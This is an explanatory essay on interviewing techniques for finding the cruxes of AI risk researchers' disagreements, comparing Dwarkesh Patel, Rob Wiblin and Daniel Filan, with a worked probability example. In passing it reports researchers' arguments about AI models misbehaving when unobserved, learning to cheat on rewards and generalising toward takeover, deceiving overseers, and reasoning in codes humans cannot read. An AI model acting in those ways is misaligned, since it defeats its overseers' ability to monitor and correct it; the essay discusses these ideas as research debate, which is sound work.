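# Interviewing techniques for finding the real disagreements of AI risk researchers

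## What a crux is and how to tell it from a performance

AI risk researchers study whether advanced artificial intelligence could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and what would prevent it. They disagree enormously about how likely such a catastrophe is. Rob Wiblin wrote in 2026 that most people who work on AI safety expect AI will probably acquire goals disastrously at odds with human ones unless somebody makes an enormous effort to prevent it. He was introducing an interview with Rohin Shah, who disagrees. Shah, head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas), has worked on the problem since 2017. He knows the arguments that alarm his colleagues, and thinks they show that catastrophe is plausible but not that anyone should expect it.

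Research papers seldom explain why informed people disagree so much, because each is written to defend one result and not its author's whole outlook. Long podcast interviews are one of the few public places where researchers lay out that outlook, and three hosts have conducted many of these interviews.

Dwarkesh Patel hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, whose tagline is "Deeply researched interviews". He often argues with his guests, who have included Dario Amodei, Ilya Sutskever, Andrej Karpathy and many historians.

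Wiblin is one of four hosts of the podcast from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people find careers with more social impact. He treats an interview as a collaboration with the guest. The show used to cover many global problems, but 80,000 Hours now presents it as a series of conversations about AI.

Daniel Filan launched AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, in December 2020 while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, according to CHAI's *Daniel Filan Launches AI X-risk Research Podcast* (2021). Filan describes the episodes as conversations with researchers about their papers, meant to bring out why they wrote them and how the work might reduce the risk of existential catastrophe.

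### Crux and double crux

To explain a disagreement, an interviewer needs to find a *crux*, a belief that, if it changed, would substantially change the person's conclusion. The word comes from double crux, a technique that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, developed for its participants. Duncan Sabien explained the technique publicly in *Double Crux* (2017), on the forum LessWrong.

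Sabien's example is a quarrel about whether middle school students should wear uniforms. Sabien would have the two people look for an underlying statement they also disagree about, for instance that uniforms smooth out class distinctions because rich and poor students can no longer judge one another by their clothes. If the supporter of uniforms would give them up on learning that this statement is false, and the opponent would accept them on learning that it is true, they have found a *double crux*, a single question that is a crux for both sides and that they answer differently.

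Once the pair find the crux, they agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms smooth out class distinctions, and otherwise should not. Sabien already counts that as winning. They still disagree about whether uniforms have this effect, but someone could go out and study that.

Taken literally, these conditions are very strict. If the second statement being true would settle the original question one way, and its being false would settle it the other way, then for these two people it is the same question in a form that is easier to check. Few beliefs about AI catastrophe depend on one statement in this way, because people hold them as probabilities and for several reasons at once. Sabien's *Double Crux*, a handbook chapter written for CFAR, allows for this. It requires only that the second statement could influence either person to change their mind, and it treats two people who put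 60% and 90% on the same claim as having a disagreement to work on. The chapter also warns that the technique "has yet to receive formal study", but the vocabulary is useful even if the method doesn't work.

### A worked example

Probabilities make the idea exact. Two imaginary researchers, A and B, put the chance of an AI catastrophe (informally called p(doom)) at 30% and 3% respectively. They disagree on two questions that might explain the gap. Question C is whether trained models will behave badly when nobody is observing them, and question E is whether powerful AI will come soon.

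For each question, each researcher has a probability that the answer is yes, a probability of catastrophe if the answer is yes, and a probability of catastrophe if the answer is no.

| Question and researcher | Chance of "yes" | Catastrophe if yes | Catastrophe if no | Total | Total with the other's chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, researcher A | 50% | 55% | 5% | 30% | 7.5% |
| C, researcher B | 5% | 41% | 1% | 3% | 21% |
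| E, researcher A | 80% | 31% | 26% | 30% | 27% |
| E, researcher B | 20% | 3.4% | 2.9% | 3% | 3.3% |

The total is a weighted average. If *p* is the chance of "yes", *y* the chance of catastrophe if yes, and *n* the chance if no, then

total = *p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *n*.

For B on question C, that gives 0.05 × 0.41 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.03. If B adopted A's view of C and changed nothing else, the sum would be 0.5 × 0.41 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.21, so B would go from 3% to 21%, most of the way to A's 30%. If A adopted B's view of C instead, A would fall from 30% to 7.5%. C is a crux for both of them, which makes it a double crux.

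If B fully accepted A's 80% on question E, B's total would rise only from 3% to about 3.3%, because B thinks that catastrophe is unlikely whether powerful AI comes soon or late. Yet E looks like the bigger dispute, since the two are 60 points apart on it and 45 points apart on C, and they could easily spend an hour-long podcast on timelines.

The reason is visible if one writes down how far the total moves:

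change in total = (new *p* − old *p*) × (*y* − *n*).

How far apart two people are on a question is only one factor in this product. The other is how much the answer matters to the person who would be changing their mind. For B, question C gives 45 points times a spread of 40 points, which is 18 points. Question E gives 60 points times a spread of half a point, which is 0.3. A listener hears the first factor, as heat. The second stays silent unless an interviewer asks for it. (Forecasting researchers have formal measures of how much a question matters, which belong with structured elicitation.)

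A crux is also specific to a particular conclusion. E hardly affects B's estimate of catastrophe, but it could easily decide whether B thinks governments should act this year. Agreeing on C wouldn't remove the whole disagreement about catastrophe. With both researchers at 50% on C, A would still be at 30% and B at 21%, because they differ on what happens once models do misbehave. Sabien expects this, and advises starting again from the new question until the search arrives at something one can research or test. The arithmetic also assumes that B can change the estimate for C without changing the others, but whatever persuaded B about C would probably shift the conditional estimates too.

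Some people have no single crux. Suppose B's 3% rests on three independent safeguards, any one of which would be enough to prevent catastrophe, and B gives each a 69% chance of working. All three fail with probability 0.31 × 0.31 × 0.31, or about 3%. If B became convinced that one of them was worthless, the estimate would rise to roughly 10%. B would have to give up on two to reach 31%, level with A. Each safeguard matters, but none of them alone accounts for the disagreement. When Wiblin asked Shah in the 80,000 Hours interview of 2026 why he thought the chances were so good, Shah answered that he had "a few different disjunctive reasons" and no one particular thing. He may well have been accurately describing a view structured like B's. Sabien advises people in this position to say so openly, even if it means announcing eight co-cruxes of which any five would be enough.

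### Performances, and why cruxes stay hidden

A speaker gives a *performance* when they shape an answer for their audience without revealing what their view rests on. It needn't be a lie. A researcher can give the same polished account of deceptive AI on ten podcasts and believe all of it, even though their 30% estimate rests on a hunch from years of watching models train. Listeners then learn the researcher's position but not what would change it.

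Hunches like that are *tacit knowledge*, which an expert uses in judging but has not put into words, and may not be able to. Sabien found that some people can list their cruxes easily, while for others the position quickly comes to feel fundamental, with no parts to examine separately. For example, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), Patel and Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, debated whether AI that automates AI research would soon produce superintelligence. Greenblatt thinks this could well happen. Patel objected that training had not yet taught AI to invent whole new ways of thinking, such as group theory in mathematics. Greenblatt replied that machine learning is a shallow field compared with mathematics, and rewards steady tinkering more than deep ideas. This claim matters a good deal to the debate. He gave reasons for it, among them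 that scaling laws (the regularities that relate a model's performance to its size and data) can be explained very quickly. But he introduced the general claim with "My sense is", and closed it in almost the same words. This honest wording marks where his arguments end and he relies on his feel for the subject.

People who talk about their work for a living acquire a set of rehearsed answers that go over well. In a 2022 80,000 Hours episode about how he and Wiblin made the show, producer Keiran Harris described guests who go on every podcast and do "exactly the same 60 minutes". Repetition alone doesn't make an answer a performance, since a person's real reason can be the one they always give. But an answer repeated to many audiences has been selected for how well it persuades or charms them.

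People in an argument also have a motive to hide their cruxes, because revealing what a view rests on shows an opponent what to attack. Sabien describes people who bury their true crux in a list of eleven supporting points, perhaps unknowingly, so that the opponent wears himself out on the other ten. From the outside, this looks exactly like a view that really rests on all eleven. An interviewer can tell the two apart by asking, for each point, how much the conclusion would change if that point were wrong.

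Employers also limit what people say in interviews. Shah began the 2026 interview by saying that the opinions were his alone, and Wiblin replied that someone speaking for Google DeepMind might sound more like a press release. Wiblin and Harris put some senior people on a list to interview after they resign or retire.

The most ordinary explanation is that nobody asked. Shah's best-developed argument in that interview concerned reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the results of its attempts. He said companies may run it on tasks that last a week or a month, but not a year. A model that learns to cheat on such tasks should learn to get a high score within that time, while taking over the world requires planning much further ahead. He then conceded that deception learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones, and that he knew of no argument that rules this out. The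 most informative follow-up would probably have been to ask how likely the carry-over is and what experiment would show it. Wiblin instead asked whether Shah wanted to react to any other common arguments, and within ten minutes of the start he changed the subject, explaining that every episode would begin to sound the same if he stayed on how likely misalignment is. That's a reasonable choice for a host with regular listeners.

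Asking outright is also difficult, because the two sides must first settle what they disagree about. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Asya Bergal asked Shah where he disagrees with people who are "more convinced of things". Her colleague Robert Long interrupted to ask which things. He suggested the claim that work on making AGI safer is extremely valuable, and Bergal replied that even this seemed a little imprecise. The interruption was useful because someone can think the work extremely valuable and catastrophe unlikely, as Shah does, and the cruxes for those two conclusions may differ.

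### Four signs that an interview reached a crux

Four signs suggest that a guest's answer is a crux rather than a performance: the guest hasn't given it on record before, it includes what would change the guest's mind, it matches what the guest later writes or does, and opponents recognise it as the point at issue. These signs follow from the definitions above, but no known study has validated them, so they can only raise or lower a listener's confidence.

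Novelty is the easiest test to apply and the weakest, because it shows that an interview was worth recording but not whether the belief is a crux. The summary of Shah's previous appearance, 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (2023), lists three observations that made him a little more optimistic: humans are muddle-headed and not very goal-oriented, planes don't crash, and universities have specific majors. The length of training tasks is not among them, so on this evidence the 2026 interview added something. But a new answer may be improvised, or may respond to three more years of AI research. A researcher who has given the same reason for a decade because it is the real one will fail this test every time.

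The most direct sign of a crux is a statement of what would change the guest's mind. Sabien's model sentence is "It would take A, B, or C to make me stop believing X". A guest who can complete it with something observable has given a crux, or at least a sincere guess at one. The guess can be wrong. Sabien points out that someone who supports dress codes for two stated reasons may see both refuted and find that they still support dress codes, for reasons they hadn't stated. So it also helps to ask what has changed the guest's mind in the past. Shah told Wiblin that Google DeepMind used to survey its researchers on their views about AI risk, and one question was what had changed their minds about safety over time. With perhaps one exception, they all named an improvement in AI capabilities, such as GPT-4. If they remembered correctly, how seriously they took safety depended mostly on how capable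 the systems were, and the arguments about deception that fill so many interviews had swayed almost none of them. This is Shah's recollection of an internal survey, and the question was about how important safety is, not how probable catastrophe is.

What people do later is harder to fake, but it is evidence of their beliefs only if they would probably have acted differently had they believed something else. Shah says the risk is plausible enough to justify a lot of effort, and he works on it full time. His work fits that view, but it would also fit if he privately put the risk at 60%, so it is little evidence of what he believes. Patel is a better case. He went into the debate with Greenblatt as a sceptic, and said this was because he expected AI progress to run short of computing power and, above all, of data from human experts. In the notes he published with the episode, he wrote that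 Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case" that the speedup is plausible. If he had only been playing the sceptic to make the episode more entertaining, he would have had no particular reason to report that his view had shifted.

A guest may sincerely explain a disagreement with people who don't hold the view in question. The other signs miss this failure, but checking whether opponents recognize the disagreement guards against it. Greenblatt told Patel that they differed partly because he expected more *transfer*, meaning that AI trained on research tasks with checkable results would also become good at the parts of science where checking is hard. This fits Patel's own worry about expert data, since data from human experts matters less if skills spread by themselves. The two men had reached nearly the same question from different sides, which is about as close to a double crux as a podcast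 is likely to get. Shah, by contrast, declined in his interview to take on the case made by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, calling it "a very deep worldview". He said that whenever he argues against one part, it feels as though he will be told, on the basis of another part, that it meant something else.

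## Dwarkesh Patel and the case for arguing with the guest

Patel has tried what Shah declined to do. In 2023 he spent about four hours giving Yudkowsky reasons why AI might not kill everyone, and Yudkowsky argued against them. Patel thinks guests are at their best when somebody argues with them. In *The mission*, a strategy document he published in December 2025, he wrote that interviews go best when he has "some take that I can bounce against my guest". He compared this to tennis, where nobody learns how good Roger Federer is by watching him hit a ball against a wall.

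Guests have rehearsed replies to anything a newcomer would ask. A specific objection is much harder to prepare for, but only someone who knows the field can come up with one. Patel said in *AMA*, a 2025 episode of listener questions, that learning a field well enough to ask interesting questions is much easier than learning to practise it.

### The routine

Patel chooses guests by asking himself whether he wants to spend one to two weeks reading everything they have written and going through all their interviews. He usually turns down influential people who ask to come on, because preparing takes far more of his time than the conversation does.

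Patel explained in *How I prep for interviews* (2026) that preparing to interview a historian or a scientist is long but straightforward work. He reads the books and papers and writes down questions as he goes. Preparing for interviews about AI is harder because there is often no textbook, so he first has to work out what to read. To prepare properly for Ilya Sutskever, he would have needed to know what Sutskever's company was working on, and then he would have had less reason to interview him. Before talking to Elon Musk about data centres in orbit, he built spreadsheet models and read papers about radiators. He also talks to guests' colleagues.

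Next he uploads books and papers from the guest's field to a project in Claude, Anthropic's language model, according to Every (2024), a technology publication whose chief executive interviewed him about his methods. He questions the model until he can tell whether he has found a blind spot in the guest's thinking or has misunderstood it. If Claude can't answer a question well, he becomes more eager to ask it, as he did while preparing to interview the geneticist David Reich. This is an easy way to screen out questions that a guest has already answered in print. But Claude might fail to answer a question because it is muddled rather than deep.

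Patel makes flashcards to remember what he learns, and a program shows them to him again at growing intervals over the years. He said in the *AMA* episode that studying a complicated subject without them felt like being a general who takes a hill, retreats, and has to climb it again the next day.

Patel values building things himself more than any other step in his preparation. Before interviewing an AI researcher, he may program the relevant algorithm from scratch, because that forces him to understand each part and how the parts fit together. Someone who only reads can miss large gaps in their understanding. Patel had been reading for days to prepare for Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, when he noticed that he didn't understand how the method adjusts a neural network. The reward comes from outside the network, so it isn't obvious how any one of the network's internal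 settings affects it.

Many of Patel's ideas come from friends who do AI research. He told two of them, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, that "all the output from the podcast" came from them and a few others in a group chat. That is surely too modest, but if Patel gets his objections from the same circle as his guests, he will be slow to question what the whole circle assumes.

Patel's last step is to write down his own view. In *Dwarkesh Podcast Progress Update* (2024), he wondered whether, instead of reading piles of possibly relevant material, he should spend the two weeks writing his take on the most interesting question in the guest's field, and then ask the guest to explain "why I'm a total moron". By 2026 he was trying to form a "hot take" on every subject he learned enough about, though he didn't publish them all. He also said the podcast had trained him to hold back his own assertions,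 let the guest make a point, and then push back. He can do both, but stating his view first tests how the guest responds to it, while waiting lets him challenge a claim the guest chose to make.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI whom Patel interviewed in 2024, says that Patel "prepared thoroughly". A guest is unlikely to write that the host prepared badly, so the transcripts are better evidence of what the preparation achieves.

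### Four hours with Yudkowsky

Patel believes the AI interviews he recorded after publishing a late 2023 essay on scaling (making models more capable by training larger ones on more data) were "far better" than those before it. The Yudkowsky interview came before the essay, and a May 2025 interview with Douglas and Bricken came after it.

In 2023 Patel relied heavily on analogies. In one, he said that Robert Oppenheimer was brilliant and had real authority over the Manhattan Project, yet built the bomb as asked and didn't secretly turn the project to his own ends. Patel asked why a human-level AI would behave differently if people set it to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Yudkowsky answered that Oppenheimer had no better options. He argued that nobody can design an atom bomb that destroys the world and gives its designer the moon, but an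 AI that designs another AI might manage something comparable. The exchange brought out one of Yudkowsky's premises, that good behaviour from someone with few options is poor evidence of how they would behave with many. But every analogy differs from the real case somewhere, so Yudkowsky only had to point out a difference to answer Patel.

Patel also kept asking for small concessions, in questions that began "Would you at least say" or "Would you at least concede". For instance, he asked whether it was better to train AI on human writing than to evolve it in a ruthless simulation. Yudkowsky granted that this might make a good outcome ten times as likely, but described the change as "0% instead of 0%". He could concede the point without changing his conclusion, because ten times almost zero is still almost zero.

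At other times Patel offered possibilities he didn't believe in. When Yudkowsky challenged him to name a goal an AI could have under which humanity flourishes, Patel suggested that it might keep people in a zoo, then withdrew the word "zoo". Yudkowsky said he had wanted a possibility that Patel thought was coherent.

The clearest support for Patel's later views on preparation is an exchange in which he didn't know enough to assess his guest's argument. Yudkowsky argued that an AI helping with alignment could use logical decision theory, a theory of rational choice Yudkowsky had invented, to trick its overseers. Patel replied that he couldn't evaluate this "because I don't know anything about logical decision theory", and went on to other questions. Neither he nor most listeners could tell whether the argument was any good.

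Still, the interview reached several cruxes, mostly through simple questions. Patel returned to the idea that people could use AI to solve alignment, since checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. Yudkowsky agreed that this was the "crux" and said he would need to see how people could verify an alignment plan from an alien mind that might be lying. Patel also asked what kind of world would have made him more optimistic. Yudkowsky described one in which AI had grown out of the methods of 2001, when people had some idea why a program produced its output.

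In his notes on the episode, reproduced in *Eliezer on The Lunar Society podcast*, Patel directs impatient listeners to the last stretch for "the crux of the conversation". In that part, he gave his reasons for thinking catastrophe less than 50% likely and let Yudkowsky attack them. His first reason was that he distrusts abstract reasoning that leads to wild conclusions. Yudkowsky got him to agree that the universe will eventually contain intelligent things designing other intelligent things, then pointed out that this is a wild conclusion too. Patel called it "a really good point".

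Patel got a more valuable answer later in his list, when he asked why there wasn't even a 1% chance that AI would help people out of the crisis, perhaps by finding ways to make humans more intelligent. Yudkowsky said the chance that this was technically feasible might be over 10% if people tried in just the right way, but he didn't expect them to try. So his pessimism rests partly on how he expects governments and AI companies to behave, and someone could disagree with him about that while accepting everything he says about the technology.

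Patel got this by stating his own position and inviting the guest to attack it. He did so a year before he described the technique in his progress update and months before he published the essay on scaling.

### Two hours with Douglas and Bricken

Douglas and Bricken both work at Anthropic, Douglas on reinforcement learning and Bricken on what happens inside AI models. In the transcript of *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, from May 2025, Patel still uses analogies, but he now backs many of his objections with facts.

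Patel began with contrary evidence from researchers at Tsinghua University, who had found that a model without reinforcement learning could answer questions as well as one with it, if it had enough tries. He asked whether the training was adding new abilities or only "putting the blinders on". Douglas said he was fairly sure that the study used the Llama and Qwen models, and that the reinforcement learning had probably used far less computing power than the original training. He added that earlier systems had learned to play Go at a superhuman level from reinforcement learning. Listeners can check these claims, unlike most of those in Patel's exchanges with Yudkowsky.

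Patel then asked why, if reinforcement learning works so well, a lab would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on the base model and only about a million on reinforcement learning. He was loosely recalling a post by Anthropic's chief executive. Douglas said labs want to get the algorithm right before they pay for a large run, and compared the choice to delaying a space launch because later ships will be faster. He added that all the labs were now spending more.

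When Douglas predicted that AI would become good at operating a computer within months, Patel also offered a different historical comparison, a 2007 language model trained on two trillion tokens (fragments of text) long before the techniques that made such models useful. He asked why computer use might not be at a similarly early stage. Douglas replied with the assumptions behind his forecast. He saw no fundamental difference between using a computer and writing software, which models already did well. He said the feedback for training was just harder to set up, and labs had put more effort into coding because it was more valuable.

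In the longest struggle, Patel asked whether an AI would be able to do his taxes by itself by May 2026, including going through his receipts. Douglas said it would if someone at one of the labs cared about it. "That's not a real prediction," Patel said, and asked whether somebody would care, in case that was "the operative crux". Bricken talked about people's reluctance to hand over such tasks. Patel told him he was evading the question, and asked for a probability. Douglas finally said he didn't expect an AI to do it with a high degree of trust. Asked about the end of 2026, he again said it depended on whether someone cared enough to train a model on the tax code.

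Patel concluded from this that the two men didn't expect an agent to be able to do jobs nobody had specifically trained it for. But Bricken thought it could. This brought them to the question of how far skills transfer, which Patel and Greenblatt also reached a year later.

The two interviews can be compared fairly directly on whether people can read a model's thoughts. In 2023 Patel argued that they can, because a language model has to think one word at a time. Yudkowsky asked whether he would worry more if somebody added a component that let the model think at length where nobody could read it. Patel said he didn't know enough about how that would work, though it sounded plausible. In 2025 he raised this possibility himself, citing *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which models come to reason in a code that humans can't follow. When Douglas and Bricken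 said that agents working mostly with one another might develop such a code, he objected that a company would still have to decide to train them together for that to happen, and they accepted the point.

Patel had made less progress on whether AI will want to take over. He asked why a model that learns to cheat on programming tests should go on to want to take over the world. Douglas said the model learns to get the reward, and if taking over served that better, it would eventually optimise for that. Patel replied that people bring up children to make a lot of money, and the children rarely turn into psychopaths. Bricken said that children have inborn tendencies to follow social norms and language models don't. The argument was much the same as in 2023, when Patel hoped that human writing would give AI something like human psychology and Yudkowsky asked why he assumed it would.

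The transcripts therefore support Patel's claim about his AI interviews best on what AI can do and how researchers train it, roughly the topics his essay covers. They are weak evidence that writing the essay caused the improvement. Douglas and Bricken were friends who had been on the show before, whereas Yudkowsky argued from general principles and made few claims that anyone could refute by citing a paper. There was also much more published research to cite by 2025. Experiments have tested more directly how an interviewer's knowledge affects the answers, though in other kinds of interview.

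### Patel's doubts

By December 2025 Patel was unsure whether the format worked. He wrote in *The mission* that guests often can't give satisfying answers to complicated questions on the spot, which leaves him frustrated "with the whole enterprise". He keeps asking himself "what did I actually learn from this interview?" If he has learned little after a week or more of research and hours of conversation, he sees little hope that the audience will learn much.

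Some of the questions that interest Patel most require knowledge of several fields and hours or days of calculation, so nobody could answer them off the cuff. He thinks it is ridiculous to expect scholars who are considering AGI for the first time to work out on air what their theories imply about it. He also expects the people who know most about AI to become less free to explain their thinking as the field grows more closed. Karpathy impressed him as a rare expert who had nothing to promote and could talk openly. Patel responded to these limits by making essays as central to his work as interviews.

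Readers who commented on the Dwarkesh Podcast website were more hopeful. One pointed out that listeners haven't done the research Patel has, so they learn from his questions even when the answers disappoint. Another proposed that he and a guest argue by email and condense the exchange into an essay. A third admired the host of the podcast EconTalk for staying on one seemingly simple point for a long time, and wanted Patel to do that more.

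Patel's complaint is less damaging if the purpose of an interview is to find cruxes. He wants to learn new things about the world, and improvised answers are often useless for that. But Yudkowsky needed only some knowledge of his own mind, not a calculation, to answer what would have made him more optimistic. The complaint is stronger when an interviewer wants a chain of conditional probabilities. Someone who thinks of a number in ten seconds may reject it after an afternoon's reflection, so the proposal to argue by email looks better in that case than anything a host can do in a studio.

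### When the host has a thesis

A host who argues a view in every interview may keep arguing the same one. Patel's is about *continual learning*, the ability to get better at a job by doing it and stay better. People can do this, but a language model loses what it picked up in a session when the session ends. Patel considers the lack of continual learning a huge bottleneck. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argued that if labs were close to building something that learns as humans do, their current approach of training models on tasks with checkable outcomes would be "doomed".

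Others doubt that the question of continual learning deserves so much attention. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read commentary on AI, noted that Patel was "really big" on the need for continual learning, but Mowshowitz wasn't convinced. *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, a 2025 reply, argues that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for AI's current path.

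Patel's thesis may lead someone trying to understand disagreements about AI risk to the wrong crux. Continual learning bears mainly on how soon AI will become very powerful, which accounted for almost none of the gap between the imaginary researchers A and B. A guest who spends the time telling Patel why he is wrong about continual learning reveals how the guest differs from Patel, but listeners may care more about how the guest differs from other researchers.

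The thesis takes up more room in some conversations than in others. In the Douglas and Bricken interview, the chapter on continual learning lasts about fifteen and a half minutes out of well over two hours, although the argument about taxes returned to a related question. In August 2026, the Dwarkesh Podcast released Patel's essay "8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning" four days before the debate with Greenblatt, but his main doubts in that debate were about computing power and expert data.

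The best reply to the objection is that everyone can see the bias of a host who has published a thesis. A host who declares no view still chooses the questions, and listeners have to guess the assumptions behind them. A stated thesis also gives guests something definite to reject. Fifteen minutes of Patel's discussion with Douglas and Bricken showed listeners where each of them stood and why. Patel said that models ought to learn on the job as people do. Bricken objected that people need a lot of showing too, since anyone opening Photoshop for the first time would watch a demonstration. He added that models are probably still much smaller than the brain, and that larger models learn from fewer examples. Douglas conceded that there was no evidence yet of models learning as efficiently as humans, but he expected them to begin learning on the job within a year or two, with social obstacles larger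 than the technical ones. Patel disagreed, because he had tried to use the models in his own business and found that they couldn't learn on the job.

The essay that made the thesis well known came out on 2 June 2025, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast archive, so Patel argued the point with Douglas and Bricken before publishing it. He says he wrote it in an afternoon to explain why the language-model scripts he had made for his business hadn't helped. He reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind later called continual learning a major bottleneck too, though he doesn't know whether they had read his essay. Their agreement suggests that continual learning matters for AI progress. That is a good reason to raise it with people who build AI, but a weaker reason to raise it with someone who worries about deception.

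One remedy is already part of Patel's 2024 recipe, in which he writes about the most interesting question in the guest's field. Before interviewing someone who fears deceptive AI, he would spend two weeks on deception. Another is to have someone else argue the opposing view. By early December 2026, the Dwarkesh Podcast had released a debate between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil about what to do next. Erdil had earlier told Patel that AGI was further off than people like Douglas believe. In a debate like that, the person objecting has held the opposing view for years, and much less depends on the host's own views.

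## Rob Wiblin and the case for a safe conversation

Wiblin had never hosted a debate when he and Harris explained their methods in *Rob and Keiran on the philosophy of The 80,000 Hours Podcast*, which 80,000 Hours released on 28 February 2022. He said the format scared him a little because he didn't know how hard to push someone in front of a large audience, and he put this down partly to cowardice. But he also thought that with well-chosen guests, listeners could learn more from a conversation in which nobody felt threatened than from a slightly adversarial interview. He said people regard the adversarial kind as serious journalism because it can expose the weaknesses in somebody's case.

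### Why Wiblin doesn't grill his guests

Wiblin doubts that pressure works on people trained to handle it. A politician can steer any question towards another subject, so the journalist spends the hour pressing for an answer and doesn't get one. Wiblin would rather accept that a guest won't talk about one thing and hear what they have to say about another. He told his interviewers in the 80,000 Hours episode that this approach might get more even out of Joe Biden, then the US president, though he granted that powerful people should sometimes face hard questions.

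Fear also makes people with no media training cagey. When Wiblin goes on shows that won't let him review the recording, he works out what he thinks while also working out how somebody might use it against him. Harris added that guests in this position will nearly always be too careful. A clumsy remark could be a disaster for them, whereas a frank one might make the interview 15% better. If they can remove a remark later, they can make it and then decide from the transcript whether it was dangerous.

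This is a good argument when fear holds a guest back, as it may for a researcher at an AI company who dreads seeing one bad sentence in a headline. But people also perform because they want to win the audience over, or because they have never worked out what their own view rests on, and the right to cut doesn't help with either. Wiblin and Harris were also generalising from their own show, without comparing how the same guests behaved under tougher questioning.

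### How they make an episode

Guests may read the questions in advance and strike out any they dislike. After the recording they get a transcript and can cut or re-record whatever they want. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, a page last updated in early 2023, describes this as a promise and records a failure to keep it. In mid-2020 some listeners found a private feed meant for staff and downloaded a rough cut of an episode. It included material that 80,000 Hours had agreed to take out, so at least one guest had said something on tape that they didn't want the public to hear. The organisation apologised to the guest and changed its hosting company.

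Showing guests the questions beforehand could lead to rehearsed answers. Wiblin tries to prevent this by persuading guests to put their notes away, because he can hear their tone change as soon as they start reading. He also jokes and swears to get them off their script. Above all, he and Harris rely on preparation and length. They often prepare five to ten pages of questions that they never ask. They like to wait until an author has finished a publicity tour, listen to the other interviews, and then ask about what those didn't cover. Sometimes they put a recording of the guest's standard talk at the start of the episode so that the interview doesn't have to repeat it.

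Wiblin and his guest then keep talking for three, four or five hours. A guest with an hour of polished material has to find something else to say by the third hour. Wiblin said that the best content often comes in the third or fourth hour, once he and the guest have answered each other several times. Listeners can't easily check this, because Harris moved the most engaging section to the front.

Some recordings took 10, 12 or even 14 hours and became a two-hour episode. This let Harris feature people with brilliant ideas who had never been on a podcast. An audio engineer took out their false starts, and Harris then cut questions that led nowhere, including those where the guest admitted to having no good answer or gave what Harris called "a non-answer". These cuts make for a better show, but they would tend to remove moments when a researcher can't say what would change their mind, which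 may be the most useful part of the interview.

The two of them thought choosing guests mattered more than anything else they did. Harris suggested that new podcasters make a 20-minute test call first and be ruthless about the results. They avoided elected politicians, and they waited to interview people with many stakeholders to please until those people had changed jobs, since any interesting remark would probably have to be cut before release. Wiblin had also stopped writing questions for "an oracle that knew everything". For instance, people who work in animal rights have sometimes wanted him to ask a guest exactly how to weigh different species, and in his first few interviews he would have done it. Now he starts from what the guest is likely to know, which would spare him some of Patel's frustration with experts who can't work out the consequences of AGI on the spot.

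### One objection, then move on

When Wiblin disagrees with a guest, he objects once, lets them reply, and leaves listeners to decide who was right. He settled on this because arguing longer seemed unproductive. Guests very often just repeated their position, and he preferred to spend the time finding out what else they thought.

But a guest who repeats an answer may have nothing better to offer, or may have reached the belief that everything else depends on. Wiblin could tell which by asking a different question, such as what the guest would expect to see if A were false. His experience is a reason not to repeat an objection, but it is weak evidence about that kind of follow-up. Patel asked Douglas about the tax return several times, changing the question as he went, and eventually learned that Douglas didn't expect an AI to do it reliably.

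Wiblin admitted that the rule misleads some listeners, who may conclude that he was persuaded because he doesn't say at the end that he still disagrees. But if he said so, he would have to let the guest reply out of politeness, and the argument would start again. He chose to save the time and leave his own opinion ambiguous, hoping that regular listeners would learn to guess it.

Harris also criticized Wiblin's habit of asking two questions at once, such as what a study found and what the guest wants to work on next, because it produces monologues. The habit also makes dodging easy, since a guest can answer the comfortable question at length without anyone noticing that they skipped the other. Wiblin, an economist who is fairly positive about markets, also said he had trouble finding guests to argue against them, because he seldom found the arguments persuasive. This may be the more serious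 problem, because a host who objects only once depends on his choice of guests to supply the other side.

### What has changed since 2022

Harris no longer seems to produce the show, since the newest episodes in his 80,000 Hours author archive date from November 2024. A year later, Hutchinson (2025) announced in *Changes to the 80k podcast* that she would run strategy so that Wiblin could focus on hosting. The podcast would hire more hosts and researchers, and might try debates. She expected about 80% of episodes to be about AI. In 2022 Harris had given almost the same outcome, waking up to find that 80% of the year's episodes were on AI, as an example of a mistake they were well placed to avoid.

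In comments on Hutchinson's announcement, several listeners complained that the AI episodes had become repetitive. Wiblin replied that he had begun to worry about this too and needed more unexpected guests and points of view. But he pointed out that an interview that covers familiar arguments very well can still persuade people who come across it on YouTube. In 2022, he and Harris had wanted every episode to contain things nobody could hear elsewhere. A host whose show can succeed by repeating good arguments has less reason to keep guests talking until they run out of rehearsed ones.

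### Neel Nanda in July 2025

Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what AI models do by examining the numbers inside them. Wiblin recorded a long conversation with him on 17 and 21 July 2025 and made two episodes from it.

In the first of these 80,000 Hours episodes, Wiblin asked Nanda how he had pictured the field four years earlier and what he had been wrong about. Nanda had once hoped that researchers might understand everything important that happens in a model, but models turned out to be too messy. He had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be "an incredibly big deal" to seeing a high chance that it would be a medium one.

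Nanda had published his conclusion about deceptive AI two months earlier, in an article called "Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI". When Wiblin asked why he believed this, Nanda said that no field of safety research could give such a guarantee. Wiblin then proposed a more specific reason, that even if people understood 90% of a model, the deception could be in the other 10%. Nanda said "Yeah" and moved on to whether findings about small models hold for larger ones. Nanda had given the same reason himself about half an hour earlier, when he said he no longer expected the unexplained part of a model to become too small to hide deception. Someone who heard only the later exchange would think the reason came from Wiblin.

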